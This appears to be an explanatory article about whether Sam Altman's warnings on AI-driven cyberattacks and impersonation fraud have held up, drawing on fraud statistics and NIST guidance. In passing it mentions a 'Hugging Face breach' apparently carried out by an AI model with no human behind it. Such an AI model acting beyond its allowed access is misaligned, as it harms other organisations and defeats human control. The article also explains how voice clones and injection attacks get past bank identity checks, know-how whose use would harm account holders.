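The largest crime that might qualify is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November 2026. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The AI's importance is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps. If he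 is right, the case shows that a company's own AI tools give intruders one more thing to attack, which is a different danger from the one Altman and Allen discussed. The loss is also far below OpenAI's threshold for severe financial harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the Binance theft would be about 3 per cent of it.

The technology outages of 11 to 17 November looked more like the scenario people feared. They hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. But the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected. AI may have contributed indirectly to one of them. The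 US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, which shows why defenders can't simply install every patch the day it arrives.

The firmer prediction has held up better. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running software agents designed for security testing on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they couldn't have had already.

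Altman's "significant threats" have therefore arrived about four months before his deadline, although mostly as more attacks of a familiar kind. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), from November, forecasts worse to come, with AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

### From a limited window to loss of control

OpenAI's warnings became more definite over the summer. On 27 August 2026, it and more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become more advanced and harder to defend against within months (Cirrone, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*). The signatories urged companies and governments to use a "limited window" to strengthen their defences.

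As with biology, the window lasts only until open-weight models catch up. In 2025 they trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months. AISI later found a narrower gap, though it cautioned that open models might not match the most recent jumps. If the lag were six months, anyone could download a model with the abilities of September's Astra by about March 2027, which would give hospitals little time to replace old equipment.

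On 2 September, the day before OpenAI released Astra, Altman said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He expected progress in safety to determine how fast companies like his could release models from then on. He was reluctant to draw large conclusions from the Hugging Face breach alone and based his call for caution on the general speed of progress.

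On 14 September, Altman posted on X that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He listed neither cyberattacks nor biological weapons. This was a change from July 2025, when he told the Federal Reserve audience that he worried less about loss of control than about a bad actor with superintelligence. He didn't explain the change, but the Hugging Face breach had given him an example of a cyberattack with no malicious person behind it.

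### Whether the warnings serve OpenAI

Critics have accused OpenAI of profiting from alarm. Some people called the Hugging Face breach a marketing stunt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), presumably because a model that can hack another company sounds impressive. Frightened companies also have a reason to buy AI defences, and OpenAI offers models for that work. AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) called the August letter tone-deaf because AI companies were asking the public to help solve a problem the companies had enabled.

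Some critics saw political motives in the policy blueprint that OpenAI published alongside the April interview. Allen and VandeHei called it partly an attempt to influence regulation before regulation could shape the AI companies. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reports that other critics saw the blueprint as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". The New Republic thought OpenAI had designed it to appeal to Democrats before the midterm elections.

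OpenAI does have these incentives, but people who don't share them have reached similar conclusions. AISI, which sells no models, found that Astra could do roughly what OpenAI said it could. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. China's top intelligence official, who has no obvious reason to help OpenAI raise money, has voiced similar concerns. The Hugging Face breach is also hard to explain as marketing, because it embarrassed OpenAI, prompted accusations that the company had broken its own rules, and delayed its research.

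Agreement from people outside OpenAI about the danger doesn't settle who should pay for the defences or how strictly governments should regulate the companies that build the models. OpenAI's interests matter a great deal on both questions. When Allen asked Altman in April which of his proposals was most doable, he named building more energy supply to keep electricity prices down, which would also help OpenAI because it needs vast amounts of power. He put audits of the most advanced AI systems among the ideas that "feel more complex".

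## The claim that AI has defeated most identity checks

At the Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, shortly before Altman listed his three "scary categories", Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked him about impersonation. He told her he was terrified that some financial institutions apparently still let customers move large sums based only on a voiceprint, a stored numerical description of a voice.

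Altman makes three claims in the Federal Reserve transcript. He said of voiceprints that "AI has fully defeated that". He then said AI had "fully defeated most of the ways that people authenticate currently, other than passwords", and mentioned apps that ask a user to take a selfie and wave. He also said he was very nervous about "a significant impending fraud crisis because of this". He was close to right about voiceprints, but his claim about most identity checks is wrong as he worded it, and the crisis is hard to find in the fraud figures so far.

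Many readers never saw Altman's broadest claim, that AI has defeated most identity checks. The Associated Press story that Fortune ran as *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive 'fraud crisis'* (2025) covered only voiceprints and the crisis, as did Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'* (2025). Duffy's CNN story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of an AI 'fraud crisis'*, quoted the broader claim. The trade publication Biometric Update also quoted it, in *Altman denounces voice, face biometrics, prophecies 'intelligence too cheap to meter'*, but left out the exception for passwords.

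Bowman replied that identifying impersonations "might be something we could think about partnering on". She then asked about teenagers who use ChatGPT for schoolwork.

### How a voiceprint check works

People can prove who they are with something they know (a password), something they hold (a phone or a bank card) or something about their body (a face or a voice). Banks adopted voice checks because thieves were stealing or guessing the answers to security questions. HSBC UK (2021) credited its voice system with stopping almost £249 million of attempted theft in a year, and reported that telephone banking fraud had halved.

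To enrol with the British bank Halifax, a customer phones, proves their identity in the usual way and repeats "My voice is my password" several times, as Halifax's *Voice ID* explains. Software then reduces the recordings to a set of numbers that describe the voice. When the customer next calls, the software does the same with the new speech and calculates how similar the two sets are. The caller passes if the score is above a threshold. Some banks skip the phrase; Ulster Bank's *Voice ID*, for example, describes a check that runs while the customer talks to staff.

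The threshold can't be set at a perfect match, because a cold or a bad phone line changes how a person sounds. Suppose a system scores similarity out of 100 and accepts anything above 80. The real customer usually scores between 83 and 95, and strangers rarely reach 40. A voice clone that scores 86 would be accepted. The bank could raise the threshold to 90, but then it would reject the real customer on many calls.

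The usual accuracy figures don't reflect this weakness. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that writes technical standards, wants biometric systems to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 tries. But that rate covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own voice or face, and not people who imitate the customer.

A bank also cannot fix the problem by guarding its files. Fidelity, the American investment company, tells customers that it stores an encrypted digital representation of the voice, not a recording. That helps if someone steals the database, but a thief can copy the voice from a video or a phone call instead.

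Allowing repeated tries raises a thief's chance of getting in. Suppose a clone passes one try in five and the bank allows three. The chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the thief gets in about 49 per cent of the time. This assumes the tries are independent. If the clone has a flaw that the software catches every time, trying again with the same clone won't help.

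In 2023, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo in Canada tested fake voices on several voice checks, after removing the traces of synthetic speech that detectors look for. Against Amazon's system for call centres, a single four-second attack worked 10 per cent of the time, and the rate passed 40 per cent within half a minute. Against weaker systems, they succeeded 99 per cent of the time within six tries. That year, the reporter Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank using his date of birth and an AI copy of his voice.

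"Fully defeated" is therefore a little strong for the better systems of 2023. But a bank could hardly accept a check that lets through 40 per cent of attackers, and voice cloning has improved since then.

NIST reached the same conclusion as Altman. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), its current guidance, says that systems "SHALL NOT" identify people by voice. NIST published the final version nine days after Altman's talk, but he can't have prompted the guidance because the first draft came out in December 2022. The rule covers government systems, so private banks are free to ignore it.

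Some financial companies have kept their voice checks. Charles Schwab's page *Schwab voice ID Service*, which offers to let customers into their accounts with the phrase "At Schwab, my voice is my password", was still online in May 2026. Fidelity's page was still online in July and Halifax's in August. However, these companies may require other checks before a large transfer, and none of them advertises how much money a caller can move with a voice alone.

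### Selfies and liveness checks

In a selfie check, software compares a new picture of the customer with a stored one or the photo on an identity document, again using a score and a threshold. A thief could hold up a photograph of the customer, so many apps add a liveness check, in which the user has to blink, turn or wave.

An attacker can beat a video identity check in two ways. The first is to hold a mask or a screen playing a fake video up to the camera, which software can try to detect by looking for signs such as glare or a flat surface. The second, called an injection attack, is to bypass the camera and feed the fake video directly into the app. Since an injection attack involves no mask or screen to detect, the app has to establish that the video came from a real camera on a trustworthy device.

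NIST still allows biometrics such as face checks, but only in combination with a physical device that the customer holds. Face-check systems must look for masks and screens, and testing should show that fewer than 7 per cent of such attacks succeed. A system that meets this standard may allow ten failures in a row before it imposes delays. If each try had an independent 7 per cent chance of success, a thief would succeed within ten tries about 52 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to require the device as well.

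### Passwords, passkeys and the word "most"

Altman's claim that AI has defeated "most of the ways that people authenticate" leaves out the methods that AI imitation doesn't defeat. The most important is the passkey. When a customer sets one up, their phone or computer creates two linked keys, gives the public key to the bank and keeps the private key. At each login, the bank sends a new challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the bank checks the signature. Even a perfect copy of the customer's voice and face doesn't help an impostor produce that signature. A hardware key works the same way but is a small separate device.

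Passkeys also protect customers who don't notice that a website is fake. The device ties each key to the bank's web address, so a fake site at another address gets nothing it can use. NIST calls this phishing resistance.

Passwords have no such protection, so they are an odd exception for Altman to choose. AI can write a convincing message that tricks someone into typing their password on a fake site, even though it can't work out a good password from a recording of their voice. Codes sent by text message have the same problem, because a thief can ask for the code and enter it on the real site seconds later. The FBI's internet crime centre received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than in any other category (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026).

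Altman may have meant only what he called the "fancy" checks, in which a customer sends a voice or face over the internet. That narrower claim is much easier to defend. It still doesn't apply to a phone that recognises its owner's face to unlock a passkey, because a thief would need the phone as well as the face.

Passkeys have a weak point in account recovery. If a bank uses a call or a selfie to restore access for customers who have lost their phones, a thief can skip the passkey and use the recovery process instead.

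### What banks and standards bodies have changed

Banks seem to be adding checks more than abandoning biometrics. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that banks increasingly combine liveness tests and injection detection with signals from the customer's device, confirmation through a separate channel and human review. He said no single "deepfake detector" could solve the problem.

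In July 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, released criteria for the guidelines' new version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The new version added requirements for detecting injection attacks.

Stronger identity checks can't stop a common kind of fraud in which the real customer passes them all. A caller pretends to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades the customer to move their savings to a "safe account". The customer logs in with their own passkey and sends the money. Benda cited a survey of 14 large banks in which the average number of these bank-impersonation scams rose 150 per cent from 2024 to 2025.

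A voice clone can make such a call more convincing, but the caller is then deceiving a person, not an identity check. ABA Banking Journal (2026) described a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call in the AI-generated voice of the company's finance chief. Altman also told Bowman about ransom calls in the cloned voice of someone's child or parent, and expected fake video calls to become "indistinguishable from reality".

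### Looking for the crisis in the fraud figures

Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2025, up 26 per cent on 2024. The FBI separately counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The table compares the AI-related losses with all reported losses for the five costliest kinds of online fraud.

| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
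|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

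About 70 per cent of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where criminals use AI to run thousands of conversations at once or to fake a celebrity's endorsement. Neither tactic requires defeating an identity check. In the types of fraud that depend most directly on impersonation, the AI-related share was about 1 per cent. Family emergency scams, which can use a relative's cloned voice, accounted for just over $5 million.

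The category closest to Altman's fear is account takeover, with about 4,700 complaints and $360 million in losses. The FBI didn't report how many of those cases involved AI. Its warning about account takeovers was about criminals who fool customers by posing as their bank, while Altman was worried about criminals impersonating customers to get past the bank.

These numbers probably understate AI's role. A victim who never realises that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI in a complaint, and the FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise it. If a voice clone fools a bank and the bank refunds the customer, the customer may not complain to the FBI. The FBI also didn't record AI-related complaints before 2025, so its figures can't show whether such complaints are rising.

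The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports from consumers, counted $15.9 billion in fraud losses in 2025, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. The FBI and FTC totals may include some of the same victims, so they shouldn't be added together. The FTC reports impersonation losses separately, but not losses involving AI. Reported losses to people posing as government agencies rose from $789 million to about $920 million, and losses to people posing as businesses rose from $866 million to nearly $1 billion (FTC, 2026). Those increases were about 15 to 17 per cent, while reported fraud losses as a whole grew by about 25 per cent. If AI impersonation were driving the growth in fraud, we would expect impersonation losses to grow faster than the total.

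Reported losses are also a small and uncertain share of the total. The FTC estimated the true cost of fraud against Americans aged 60 and over in 2025 at between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). The AI-related losses that the FBI counted for all ages are far smaller than the gap between those two figures.

Banks' own monitoring comes closer to what Altman described. ABA Banking Journal reported that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions increased about twentyfold in 2024, and that voice fraud in banking grew by roughly another 30 per cent in 2025. Banks flagged around one call in 750 as suspicious. These figures cover only attempts that somebody noticed, so they leave out cloned voices that fooled the bank.

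Record fraud losses might justify the word "crisis", but Altman predicted that AI's defeat of identity checks would cause one, and the official figures contain little sign of that. The figures are also early, because only the last five months of 2025 came after his warning and the official totals for 2026 won't appear until 2027.

### Altman's other company

Altman co-founded and chairs Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin), which scans people's irises with a metal orb to show that each user is a unique human. Biometric Update accused him of using the talk to "plant the seed" for World by telling bankers that face and voice checks no longer work while his other company offers an alternative.

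Altman has a conflict of interest, and he didn't mention World when he answered Bowman. This barely weakens his claim about voiceprints, because NIST reached the same view and has nothing to sell. It matters more for his claim about "most" identity checks. That claim went well beyond the evidence and left out passkeys, which anyone can use without an iris scan.

World also solves a different problem from the one Bowman asked about. Alex Blania, who runs Tools for Humanity, said that people verified by World remain "fully anonymous to the platform", according to IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. A dating site might want to know only that a user is a real person, but a bank has to know *which* person is asking for the money. World has also had trouble persuading governments that it is safe, and data protection regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain are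 among those that have investigated it.

### What OpenAI built and released

Altman told the bankers that "just because we are not releasing the technology doesn't mean it doesn't exist". Duffy inaccurately paraphrased this as a statement that OpenAI wasn't building impersonation tools. That would have been false, because in March 2024 OpenAI had announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company gave access to a small group of partners, held back a general release because of the risk of misuse, and urged banks to phase out voice checks. Altman was therefore right when he said in 2025 that OpenAI had tried to warn people.

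His statement about not releasing the technology became harder to defend ten weeks after the talk, when OpenAI launched the Sora 2 video model with an app that could put a user's face and voice into generated scenes. Users first had to record themselves, a step meant to ensure consent. That consent separates the app's intended use from fraud, and Sora made short clips rather than live video, so it was a poor tool for fooling someone on a call. But OpenAI was now offering the public a way to copy a person's face and voice. In March 2026, it announced that it would close the app.

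OpenAI's restraint with Voice Engine had made little difference to thieves. Cox had made his voice clone with a commercial service from the start-up ElevenLabs two years before Altman warned that "some bad actor is going to release it".
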